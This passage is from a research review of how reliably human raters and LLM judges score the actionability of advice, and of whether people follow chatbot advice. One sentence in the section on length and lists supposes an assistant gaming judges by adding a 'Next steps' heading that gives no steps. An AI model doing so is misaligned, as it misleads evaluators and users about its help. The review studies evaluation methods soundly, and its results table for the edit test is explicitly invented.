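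The improvement for correctness is also less impressive than it looks. Agreement was measured with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, however lopsided the scores are. When physicians rated single sentences, nearly all of them passed, with average correctness between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. On a yes-or-no scale, two raters who each marked a random 97% of answers correct without reading them would reach a Randolph's kappa of 0.88. The high figures therefore don't show that the physicians could find the mistakes. The choice of statistic also mattered in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), where Randolph's kappa was generally modest but Krippendorff's alpha was generally poor for the same ratings.

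Scoring each sentence instead of the whole answer changed the scores as well as the agreement. The doctors' answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated them whole, but 0.99 when they rated them sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for better content. This halo effect could also make a long answer seem more actionable than a short one with the same steps.

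Rating six sentences from an answer took nearly eight minutes, compared with four minutes for rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences gave similar results to rating six and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

### PEMAT scores for chatbot answers

PEMAT's developers reported an average kappa of 0.58 for actionability on conventional health materials. Researchers now often use the tool on chatbot answers, but they report agreement in such different ways that the results are hard to compare.

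Four studies show the range. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* (Ispir, Aslan and Akay, 2026) tests four chatbots on 33 dental questions in Turkish. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* tests three chatbots on 30 questions. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education* covers ten common searches. *Comparative analysis of the effectiveness of microsoft copilot artificial intelligence chatbot* compares Copilot with Google's search results on infertility and has the oldest answers, from May 2024.

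Most of the agreement figures in the table are intraclass correlations (ICCs), where values near 1 are best.

| Topic | Answers | Raters | Actionability score | Agreement on actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental questions | 132 | Three dentists | Means of 74–79% | ICC 0.45 for one rater, 0.71 for the average of three |
| Oesophageal cancer | 90 | A doctor and a nurse | Medians of 50–67% | ICC 0.85 |
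| Dry mouth | 10 | Two oral medicine specialists | Reported mean of 80% | None given; kappa 0.77 for the whole tool |
| Infertility (Copilot) | 20 | Two urologists | Mean of 30% | ICC above 0.90 |
| Infertility (Google) | 20 | The same two urologists | Mean of 1% | ICC 0.88 |

In the dental study, raters agreed more on actionability than on anything else. One dentist's score had an ICC of 0.45 for actionability, 0.24 for clinical accuracy and 0.15 for overall quality. Ispir and colleagues suggest that agreement was higher with PEMAT because it breaks the judgement into separate items. But the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for actionability runs from −0.02 to 0.72 and overlaps heavily with the others.

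The dentists also had little variation to detect. Gemini's answers averaged 79% with a standard deviation of only 3 points, so most must have scored close to 80%, or four points out of five. The scoring rules affected the results more than the choice of chatbot did. Average actionability fell by about 15 points when Ispir and colleagues replaced an earlier method that used a fixed number of items with PEMAT's official rules, while the best and worst chatbots were only five points apart.

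The two raters in the oesophageal cancer study trained on the scoring criteria and practised on ten pilot answers, which may help to explain their ICC of 0.85. They didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, and the researchers calculated agreement from their original scores. But agreement was almost the same on all six instruments (0.83–0.86), including a single overall rating of quality from 1 to 5, so PEMAT's separate items had no advantage with these raters. The chatbots also differed more in actionability than those in the dental study, which makes a high ICC easier to reach.

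The kappa of 0.77 for dry mouth combines understandability and actionability. The raters disagreed only about whether the answers included a summary, which is an understandability item, so they apparently agreed on every actionability item. That wasn't difficult, because only one of the five actionability items varied between answers. All ten answers identified an action, addressed the reader directly and gave manageable steps, and none had a visual aid. Six included a tangible tool and four didn't. These results imply six scores of 80% and four of 60%, which would make the mean 72% rather than the reported 80%.

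The two urologists in the infertility study scored the answers separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on final scores. The study reports only the agreed scores, so readers can't see which answers the urologists had scored differently or by how much. The agreed scores for Google were also nearly uniform, with 0% for 19 of the 20 answers and 20% for the other. If the original scores were close to the agreed ones, the ICC of 0.88 depends on very few answers.

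Sometimes researchers can't calculate agreement on actionability. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, two urologists reached an ICC of 0.84 for understandability, but they marked so many actionability items "not applicable" that the scores varied too little to estimate agreement. They may have used that option more freely than PEMAT's guide permits. In *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, agreement between two dentists was high for understandability but only "acceptable" for actionability.

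Even when the raters on one team agree well, their scores also may not be comparable with another team's. In the oesophageal cancer study, the median actionability scores for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao were 60%, 67% and 50%. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, which is about bruised lungs, they were 80%, 80% and 58.5%. *Large language models and child mortality* reported an overall median of zero for four chatbots.

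The questions probably explain some of this, since someone who asks what causes a disease may not need any steps. The infertility researchers gave the same reason for their low scores. But one team may also have been stricter than another. Two strict raters can agree perfectly, so a high ICC within each team wouldn't reveal the difference. To check for it, the teams would have to score some of the same answers.

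### Which design choices raise agreement?

Most of these comparisons are between studies that differed in several ways, so they can't isolate the effect of one choice. An exception is *RubricBench* (2026), in which the same people chose the better of two answers using two sets of criteria. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written criteria, but only 61% with criteria from Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give about 50%. These figures measure accuracy rather than agreement, but they show how much raters depend on the criteria they are given.

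Clear definitions of each score seem to help even raters without professional knowledge. Ariel and Laban gave two members of the public a definition of each score and some worked examples, and tested whether they understood the instructions. On 191 items, the raters' weighted kappa was between 0.79 and 0.89 on the three scales of a benchmark for reassurance that replaces help. Their average scores matched the researchers' own about as closely. The researchers had stratified the sample, which may have spread out the scores and made a high kappa easier to reach.

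Professional expertise looks less important for agreement. Despite their expertise, the dentists agreed only moderately on actionability, and the physicians agreed poorly on whether an answer communicated risks. An evaluator still needs experts to score correctness, but may be able to use trained members of the public to score actionability.

Splitting actionability into narrow items helps only if each item has a clear threshold. PEMAT's item on whether a material identifies any action is very narrow, yet the developers' raters agreed on it less than on any other item. Raters need to know, for example, whether "You could speak to a lawyer" counts as an action. Practice on shared examples can settle such cases, but agreement among Molich and colleagues' raters fell back when they moved on to new comments. After calibrating, a team should therefore check its agreement again on answers it hasn't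 discussed.

Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more stable without changing the rubric. In the dental study, averaging raised the ICC from 0.45 for one dentist to 0.71 for three. By the same formula, it would be about 0.80 for five.

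## Can a language model score it reliably?

An evaluator can't have five people read each of thousands of answers, so the practical alternative is an LLM judge. We can compare LLM judges directly with people on RevUtil, the dataset of peer-review comments on which pairs of people reached a weighted kappa of 0.61 for actionability.

### Agreement with people

Sadallah and colleagues had several models score RevUtil's 1,430 comments and averaged each model's agreement with the three human raters:

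| Scorer | Weighted kappa with human raters on actionability |
|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | 0.31 |
| Selene 1 Mini, a ready-made judge | 0.19 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, a ready-made judge | 0.08 |

Selene and Prometheus are trained to score text against any rubric a user supplies. Selene is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, yet it did worse here than the ordinary version. But the ranking depends on the prompt. When the models had to write a reason before giving a score, the ordinary Llama model fell to 0.06 and Prometheus rose to 0.17. GPT-4o fell from 0.40 to 0.28.

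Examples seem to have helped more than reasons did. Sadallah and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 25 scored comments with each request, five for each level of the scale. On the 1,208 comments where at least two people had agreed, its kappa with the human scores was 0.54, compared with 0.72 between people. The fact that these comments are easier to score probably explains only a little of the rise from 0.40, because the fine-tuned model gained just 0.04 on them.

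Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-4o score 10,000 more comments, with examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned the small model on most of the results. Even with this second-hand training, the model's agreement with the three human raters came within 0.10 of their agreement with one another. The gap may be smaller with less carefully chosen raters, who might agree with one another no better than the fine-tuned model agreed with these three.

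### Why GPT-4o scored some comments too low

Sadallah and colleagues examined comments on which GPT-4o's actionability score differed from the majority human score by more than two points. GPT-4o gave the lower score in 90% of them, often because it treated a reviewer's question as vague. The sample was only about ten comments, so the percentage is very rough. The rubric's guidance on questions is ambiguous, which may partly explain the errors.

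The same tendency could affect scores for advice. An assistant might ask the tenant, "Did you give your landlord a forwarding address?" A tenant who didn't can send one today, but a judge that scores questions as vague would give this one a low score.

The fine-tuned model also scored comments lower than a person did. Sadallah and colleagues used it to compare comments from human reviews of 20 papers with comments from reviews by GPT-4, an older model. The fine-tuned model's average actionability score was 2.34 for the human comments and 1.89 for GPT-4's. One of the researchers scored the same comments, and those averages were 3.15 and 2.91. Both sets of scores favored the human reviews, but only the model's showed a statistically significant difference. An evaluator who relied on the model alone would have been more confident in the result than the human scores justified.

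### Newer judges on the same data

Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, tested newer models on RevUtil and counted how often their scores exactly matched the reference scores. On actionability, OpenAI's o3-mini matched 49% of the time and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, matched 40%. But GPT-5.2 matched 66% of the time on whether a comment shows what is wrong and where. SciRM, a model with about 7 billion parameters that the researchers had trained partly on RevUtil, matched 62% of the actionability scores.

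These figures can't show whether judges improved much after GPT-4o, because most or all of the reference scores probably came from GPT-4o itself. Şahinuç and colleagues merged RevUtil's human scores with the much larger set from GPT-4o. Their test set has 1,000 comments, the same number that Sadallah and colleagues had set aside for testing from the comments GPT-4o scored. A newer judge would therefore lose marks for understanding questions better than GPT-4o, and SciRM gained marks for learning GPT-4o's habits. Exact matching is also a stricter measure than weighted kappa.

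One published example shows how uncertain the reference scores are. A reviewer complains that a paper's test data contain only short outputs, which is a limited basis for its claims. The reference score is 1, meaning the comment gives the paper's authors nothing to do, and Şahinuç and colleagues count a smaller model's score of 3 as an error. But in RevUtil's own illustration of the scale, a complaint that the number of baselines is "a bit small" gets a 2, because the authors can infer that they should add more. By the same reasoning, the authors in the first example could infer that they should add longer outputs.

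How well current models can use this scale is therefore still unknown. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare the models' scores with human scores, using only the 1,430 comments that humans scored. Even models that did well on this test might not score accurately with PEMAT, which rates whole answers rather than single comments.

### FinGrAct's step-by-step checks

A judge may do better if it has smaller decisions to make. FinGrAct, the framework from Eldifrawi and colleagues for scoring explanations of why a claim is false, divides the work as follows:

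1. GPT-4 splits the claim into separate statements, compares each with the evidence supplied, and lists every error with its correction.
2. It checks, yes or no, whether the explanation points out each error and gives each correction.
3. It checks whether the explanation's links work, are relevant and support the corrections. In the basic version it relies on what it already knows about the links. In the fuller version a program fetches each page and summarises its text.
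4. A fixed formula converts the answers into a score out of 6 and rescales it to a maximum of 5.

Suppose someone claims that landlords have 14 days to return a deposit and must pay a $500 fine if they are late, when the law gives 30 days and sets no fine. An explanation reads, "The limit is 30 days, not 14," and links to the law. It earns one point out of two for pointing out one of the two errors, and one out of two for correcting it. If the link counts only for that correction, it also earns one out of two. The total is 3 out of 6, or 2.5 on the final scale.

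Eldifrawi and colleagues tested FinGrAct on 203 explanations that three trained students had scored, with a high Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. They compared it with G-Eval, which gives GPT-4 a definition of the quality and some general instructions, and with Prometheus, which gets a detailed rubric:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | With page text retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| FinGrAct | 0.46 | 0.52 |
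| Prometheus | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| G-Eval | 0.15 | 0.21 |

FinGrAct and G-Eval both use GPT-4, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the instructions. But the comparison favours FinGrAct, because the students had also scored errors, corrections and sources separately. FinGrAct therefore followed nearly the same procedure as the students, while G-Eval worked without their criteria. The result is good evidence for giving a judge the raters' own rubric, but weaker evidence that three stages are better than one well-written prompt. Even FinGrAct's best correlation is modest, given how closely the students agreed with one another.

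These correlations also can't show how well a judge scores actionability by itself, because FinGrAct's definition includes correctness.

The general judges made the opposite mistake to the one GPT-4o made on RevUtil. G-Eval scored explanations written by GPT-4, its own underlying model, at least two points higher than people did in 99 of the 203 cases and at least two points lower in 12. For FinGrAct the numbers were 17 and 4. Eldifrawi and colleagues interpret the high scores as bias towards the judge's own writing. But the counts cover only explanations by each judge's own underlying model, so a judge that scored every model's explanations too high would produce the same figures.

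### How strict is the judge?

Judges therefore seem to have no common tendency that an evaluator could correct for. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much they differ when marking essays, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Twelve judges from four companies each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. Yet all twelve correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation ignores how high or low a judge's scores are overall.

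The difference matters when there is a pass mark. At a mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Nova Lite, an inexpensive and strict judge from Amazon. Correcting its average error with 100 human-scored essays reduced that share to 10%, but another 16% of the essays then passed despite failing on the human score. A strict judge would also fail answers that humans would pass at the 70% threshold that many researchers apply to PEMAT, however well it ranked the answers.

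A model update can also change the scoring standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had, so an evaluator who switched partway through a study might think the writing had got worse. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays before and after a change would usually reveal four of the five version differences in the study. Detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

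Asking the same judge again doesn't solve the problem, though it does help with random variation, which can be considerable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed when two small models repeated a judgement at a setting that allows some randomness. But most of Sunkavalli's judges were already consistent, and averaging more of their scores made the result more precise without correcting its error.

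Using several different judges is better than running one judge several times, though the judges may not be fully independent. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), judges disagree about twice as much across model families as within them, so five models from one company are a weaker check than five from different companies. The paper also estimates that, on a scale from 0 to 5, two systems must differ by 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, before the difference stands out from the noise of LLM scoring. The median improvement that researchers reported was 0.28 points. A 0.3-point lead in actionability might well disappear with different questions or judges.

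### Do judges keep criteria apart?

A language model's actionability scores could agree with people's and still depend heavily on how it rates the answer overall. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, used the fine-tuned RevUtil model to score about 1,000 reviews from each of a series of AI conferences. Its scores for actionability were highly correlated with its scores for grounding. Kuznetsov and colleagues think this is partly because both depend on whether a comment makes a claim at all. Their combined measure of review quality correlated with human ratings at 0.5 to 0.8, but actionability was only one of its six parts, so this result can't establish whether the actionability scores measured actionability.

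*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the halo effect in LLM judges "criteria entanglement". It is hard to measure because similar scores on different criteria can be right. A good writer often does well on both grammar and argument, and a careful assistant may give advice that is both clear and correct.

Sunkavalli dealt with this by first predicting each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The next step was to check whether a judge that gave an essay more than predicted for one criterion, such as grammar, also gave it more than predicted for another, such as argument. Without a halo effect, the differences between actual and predicted scores should be roughly unrelated across criteria. Their correlation averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49.

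Whether that is worse than people is unclear. Sunkavalli's planned comparison used trained raters' scores on two other sets of essays, in English. The raters showed almost no halo effect on one set and a correlation of about 0.26 on the other, so the judges seemed to be at least as bad as people. But the result reversed when the judges scored the same English essays on the same qualities:

| Essay set | Judges (median) | Two human raters |
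|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' scores were the same in both comparisons, but their halo figures rose because Sunkavalli had calculated the predictions from people's and judges' scores together. Since the statistic can change this much when the scores don't, it is a poor basis for saying who has the larger halo effect. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

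There is clearer evidence that scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces the halo effect. When six inexpensive judges did this instead of scoring all five criteria at once, the median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This supports the approach Rao and Callison-Burch took in Autorubric.

Separate calls also prevent a related problem, rubric interference, in which the verdict on one criterion changes because of the other criteria in the prompt. Interference needn't make scores more alike. A judge might pass the tenant's letter on "gives a next step" when that is the only criterion, but fail it when the next line of the rubric asks for a complete action plan. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out four ways to detect it, each of which leaves the answer unchanged:

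- expansion, which compares a criterion judged alone with the same criterion in the full rubric
- subsetting, which compares a smaller group of criteria with a larger one
- reordering, which shuffles the criteria
- noise, which adds criteria from an unrelated conversation

In the expansion test on health conversations, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria, but all the verdicts stayed the same in only 36% of conversations. The second figure mostly follows from the first, because if each of ten verdicts has an 11% chance of changing, all ten will stay the same only about 30% of the time. Randomness can't explain the changes, since repeating a judgement with the same model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. The test set was small, apparently about 50 conversations, and all the judges were small or medium-sized open models.

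Scores on a scale were less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. On a dataset with only three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, about 30% of Qwen3-32B's scores changed between the two methods. Yes-or-no items are therefore probably better when an evaluator has to put several criteria in one call.

None of this shows that judges score a criterion correctly when they see it alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests three fast, cheaper LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 pairings of a text with a criterion, from seven benchmarks with human labels. The judges scored one criterion at a time and then the whole rubric at once, which made little difference to the main conclusions about accuracy. In both modes, the judges agreed with one another more than with people on graded criteria. On one dataset of assistants'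 replies, with one criterion per call, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges but 0.31 between judges and people. The best of the three judges matched the human label exactly 55% of the time, less than the 60% that would have come from giving every reply the same score.

This is compatible with Sunkavalli's finding, because Rao and Callison-Burch compared accuracy, cost and shared mistakes but didn't measure halo. A judge can keep its score on one criterion from influencing the other and still get both wrong. Separate calls are worth using when the evaluator wants to know which quality an answer lacks, but the scores still need to be compared with human scores.

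Statistics that measure only whether a judge's scores are consistent don't show whether they are accurate. Feuer and colleagues' *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) uses one such statistic, Cronbach's alpha, to compare four judges on one benchmark, calculating it for each criterion across the questions. Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a higher alpha needn't mean a more accurate judge, because a judge that repeats its mistakes can look more consistent. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. A coefficient similar to alpha was 0.52 both for its verdicts and for a set of verdicts with no errors. The value mostly reflected how much the answers differed.

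### Length, lists and wording

Even if an answer's correctness doesn't affect its actionability score, its formatting could. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) surveys earlier findings that LLM judges give higher scores to features such as longer explanations, confident phrasing and text that imitates the rubric, even when the reasoning is unsound. An assistant could exploit the preference for rubric-like text by putting the heading "Next steps" above a paragraph that doesn't give any steps.

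Length is harder to interpret than the other two. In Zhu's test, longer answers did meet more of the criteria, with a correlation of 0.63 between the number of sentences and the true score. The specific answer to the tenant, which a judge should score higher, is also much longer than the general one, mainly because it contains a letter and two routes. To show that the judge is rewarding length itself, an evaluator would have to add words that don't make the answer more helpful and see whether the score rose.

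Zhu's judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from answers but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Many of the answers included sentences that were on the right topic but didn't make the point on the checklist. This kind of error seems especially relevant to actionability, because a lenient judge might similarly accept "You may have legal options" when the criterion requires the answer to name the tenant's options.

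Li and colleagues studied layout by giving judges a reference answer and then rewriting weaker answers to copy its structure and typical phrases, without improving their content. The judges often overrated the rewritten answers, particularly in mathematics, where words such as "therefore" made a solution look more rigorous. The experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025 and didn't test numbered lists. But if the rubric's example of an actionable answer is a numbered list, a judge may well favor numbered lists.

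Changes to the rubric can affect a score as much as changes to the answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared prompts, scales and ten reasoning models. When the judges marked answers right or wrong, more detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points, but accuracy usually changed little. More detail can therefore make a judge stricter without making it more accurate, which complicates Eldifrawi and colleagues' advice to provide more of it. In Sunkavalli's audit, rewording the rubric hardly changed the order of the judges by strictness on the Portuguese essays but changed it considerably on the English ones.

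A more worrying possibility is that the judge pays too little attention to what the criterion means. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria for health conversations, so that answers that had passed should now fail, and vice versa. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict on only 17% of answers from one model and 32% from another. Bagaria and colleagues could also predict many of its verdicts from the criterion alone, which may be reasonable because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The judge's failure to respond to reversed criteria is more serious, although Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024 and current judges may do much better.

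### A two-way edit test

An evaluator can test whether a judge separates actionability from correctness by changing one quality of an answer while keeping the other the same. Bagaria and colleagues ran a simpler version with a single criterion. They had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it, then had the judge assess each. The verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the failures may have come from flawed answers, since another small model wrote them, so people should check every edit before the judge scores it.

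For actionability and correctness, the test needs two edits to each answer. The evaluator could start with the specific answer to the tenant and make these versions:

- **Steps removed, facts kept.** The answer still gives the 30-day limit, the date on which it ran out, and the cost and length of mediation and court. The letter and the instruction to send it are gone.
- **One fact falsified, steps kept.** The letter now says that the law gave the landlord 14 days, until 15 March. Everything else is the same.

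The first edit should lower only actionability, though not to the bottom of the scale, because the tenant can still compare the two routes. The second edit should lower only correctness, so it has to change both the limit and the date. Otherwise the letter would contradict itself and become harder to follow. The false fact also shouldn't make a step impossible, as a link to a missing form would.

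The judge should see each version in a separate call, with one criterion at a time, so that it can't compare the versions. The invented results below show the average change in score for three judges over 100 answers, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Illustrative results | Steps removed: actionability | Steps removed: correctness | Fact falsified: actionability | Fact falsified: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
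| Judge A | −2.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Judge B | −1.8 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Judge C | −2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Judge A scores actionability separately from correctness. Its actionability score fell by 0.1 when the fact changed. That drop could easily be chance if the changes for individual answers have a standard deviation of about one point, because the standard error over 100 answers would then be 0.1.

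Judge B has a halo effect. Removing the steps lowered the actionability score by 1.8 points and the correctness score by 0.9, half as much. The false fact lowered correctness by 1.6 points and actionability by 1.2, three-quarters as much. An evaluator using this judge would find that answers with mistakes also seemed vague, and might ask the developers to rewrite steps that were already clear.

Judge C probably didn't notice the mistake, since its correctness score hardly moved when the fact changed. Its actionability score didn't move at all, but that may not mean it can separate actionability from correctness. The evaluator should run the test again with the text of the law in the prompt. If correctness then falls and actionability stays where it was, the judge can separate the two but didn't know the law. If both fall, the judge is prone to the halo effect, and the first test didn't reveal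 it.

Two further edits would show whether presentation affects the scores. The evaluator could turn the original answer into a numbered list with the same wording, and could lengthen it by repeating points it already makes. Neither edit gives the tenant anything new to do, so a large rise in actionability would mean that the judge was rewarding layout or length. The shortened version in the main test also needs a check for length, because a judge biased toward long answers would score it lower even if the missing sentences had been useless. The evaluator could rule this out by repeating some of the remaining facts until the shortened version is as long as the original.

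## Do people follow advice more when it is concrete?

Even if a judge recognises usable steps perfectly, people may not take them. The earlier calculation of when concreteness helps relies on the assumption that people are more likely to act on concrete advice. Experiments on planning, most of them without AI, support this assumption fairly well. A large chatbot trial does not, although it tested the assumption less directly than its design suggests.

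### The AI Security Institute trial

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, report a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a personal problem to do with health, careers or relationships. The researchers randomly varied three parts of the model's instructions:

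- **Actionability:** the model had to make any advice actionable, or could give any kind of advice.
- **Safety:** the model had a long list of professional safeguards to follow, or only a brief instruction to keep the user safe.
- **Personalisation:** the model received the user's demographic details and questionnaire answers, or did not.

These made eight versions of the chatbot. A ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice.

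Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had. The three changes to the instructions made little difference:

| Change to the instructions | Said they followed the advice | Well-being at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information added | Rose from 73.6% to 77.7% | Slightly higher |
| Actionable advice required | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Safeguards added | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

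The 75.6% is less striking next to the control group's 59.5%. GPT-4o often made suggestions about hobbies too, and most people said they had followed them. Some probably had, since trying a new board game is easy and pleasant. But people may also say so out of politeness, or because they remember doing something vaguely similar.

Participants didn't seem to be more cautious when more was at stake. An AI grader rated the main advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people reported following even high-stakes advice. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% did. These are correlations, because the researchers couldn't ethically assign people to serious problems.

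The trial didn't measure whether the advice was correct, but a filter blocked replies that looked harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all the model's messages to be potentially harmful. They had trained the filter on experts' ratings of harm, but the experts often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.35 for medical advice and 0.11 for mental health. Before training, the researchers dropped the raters who agreed least and the examples with the largest disagreements, so the filter's 96% accuracy applies to fairly clear cases.

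### Did the advice improve well-being?

Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood, health, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower immediately after the conversation than people who had discussed a hobby. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the difference was small. By the follow-up it had shrunk to 0.02, which could easily be due to chance.

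Personalisation raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05 compared with chatbots without personal information, but people with a personalised chatbot were no better off than the control group. Luettgau and colleagues think personal information probably offset some of the drop in well-being from discussing a problem rather than providing a benefit of its own.

People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than people who didn't. But in the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. It's therefore hard to attribute the improvement to the content of the personal advice. People who are ready to change something may both follow suggestions and feel better afterwards, whatever the suggestions are.

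The averages don't seem to hide a group that the advice harmed. On short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6–8% of people in each condition, including the control group, got noticeably worse. The study compared advice with a conversation about hobbies, so it can't show how people would have felt after no conversation. Well-being is also a crude measure of whether advice helped with some of these problems. Good careers advice, for example, might get someone a pay rise next year without changing how they feel in two weeks.

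### What did the actionability prompt change?

The result for actionability is probably not strong evidence against concrete advice, because the prompts in the paper's supplement suggest that the two groups' advice differed less than concrete advice differs from vague advice. The general prompt told GPT-4o to engage with people "much like a good friend would" and to give any advice that could help. The other prompt told it to act like "a skilled counsellor, therapist, or physician" and added, "Good actionable advice is usually specific, tailored to the problem, and often repeatable." It gave avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed as a good example and "try to work less" as a bad one.

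The general prompt didn't instruct the model to be vague, and a good friend might well suggest giving up coffee in the evening, so both groups may have received plenty of concrete advice. The prompts also gave the model different roles. If people are more willing to take advice from a friend than from someone who sounds like a therapist, that preference could have cancelled out a benefit from concreteness.

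The actionability described in the prompt also differed from the kind that would help the tenant. The prompt listed contacting a professional as an actionable step, so "You could speak to a lawyer" might have qualified. It discouraged advice that relies heavily on other people, which could count against a letter asking the landlord to pay. It didn't mention scripts, choices or tradeoffs.

Luettgau and colleagues checked the effect of the actionability prompt by measuring advice density, the share of the chatbot's messages that contained advice. The prompt raised density by only 0.02, compared with a difference of 0.52 between conversations about problems and conversations about hobbies. The paper's other estimates imply that nearly all of the rise came from the versions without the long list of safeguards.

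Density is a poor check on actionability, though. The AI grader's instructions give "You might want to try meditation" as an example of advice, so a vague suggestion counted as much as a detailed one. A message with one suggestion also counted as much as a message with five. The prompt could therefore have made the advice much more concrete without changing the density. It made the chatbot's messages about 42 words longer on average, but it is unclear whether the extra words included clearer steps. If raters had scored a sample of the transcripts for actionability, the researchers would know whether one group had received more actionable advice than the other.

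### Could the trial have missed an effect?

Self-reports might have hidden a real benefit of concrete advice. Suppose a chatbot tells one person to exercise more and another to walk for 20 minutes before breakfast every day. The first can take the stairs twice and truthfully report following the advice, while the second might walk on eight mornings out of fourteen and report not following it. People can tell more easily when they have fallen short of concrete advice, so fewer of them might report following it even if it changed their behaviour more.

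The trial could also have missed a small effect. About 970 people per prompt completed the follow-up, so the difference between the two prompts has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points and would need to be about 4 points to be statistically significant. Personalisation barely reached that threshold, with a difference of 4.1 points (95% interval 0.2 to 8), and actionable wording didn't reach it. The trial therefore doesn't establish that personal information matters more than actionable wording.

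Personalisation may have worked partly by making the advice more actionable. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personal information let the model give advice that was more feasible for the user. The specific answer to the tenant also depends on personal information, since an assistant needs the moving date to work out that the money was due by 31 March. Newer evidence gives little support to another possible explanation, that personalisation made people more comfortable with the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert, but personalising the model didn't seem to increase that comfort. Being comfortable asking for advice also doesn't necessarily make people willing to follow it.

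Participants' ratings of how concrete the advice was didn't predict whether they followed it. Their intention to follow it was the strongest predictor, and they followed surprising advice somewhat more often. But the analysis included all the ratings at once, so if concrete advice works by making people intend to act, controlling for intention would hide much of its effect. The ratings may also have been a poor guide to concreteness, as readers' ratings of printed materials seemed to be in the public test of PEMAT.

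One result does point towards a benefit, as conversations with a higher density of advice were more likely to lead to action. This could mean that people act more when they get more suggestions, but users also influence how much advice they get. Someone determined to sleep better may get more suggestions because they keep asking what to try, but would have acted anyway. The correlation was no stronger under the actionable prompt than under the general one.

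The trial is good evidence that telling GPT-4o to be actionable didn't greatly change how many people reported following its advice, which is useful for developers who hope to change users' behaviour by adding a paragraph to a prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the tenant would be equally likely to act on the general answer and the specific one. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people one answer or the other, with the same facts in both, and counting the letters they send.

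### The tetanus experiment

A much older experiment varied concreteness more directly and measured what people did. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) tried to persuade people to get a tetanus shot. They varied how frightening the message was and whether it gave a specific plan for action or only a general recommendation. According to a retelling by the storytelling site Anecdote, the participants were final-year Yale students, and the university's health centre was already offering the shots free.

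Fear made people more favourable towards the shots and more likely to say they would get one, but it was the specific plan that significantly increased the number who did. If Leventhal and colleagues had asked only about intentions, they would have concluded that the frightening message worked better than the plan.

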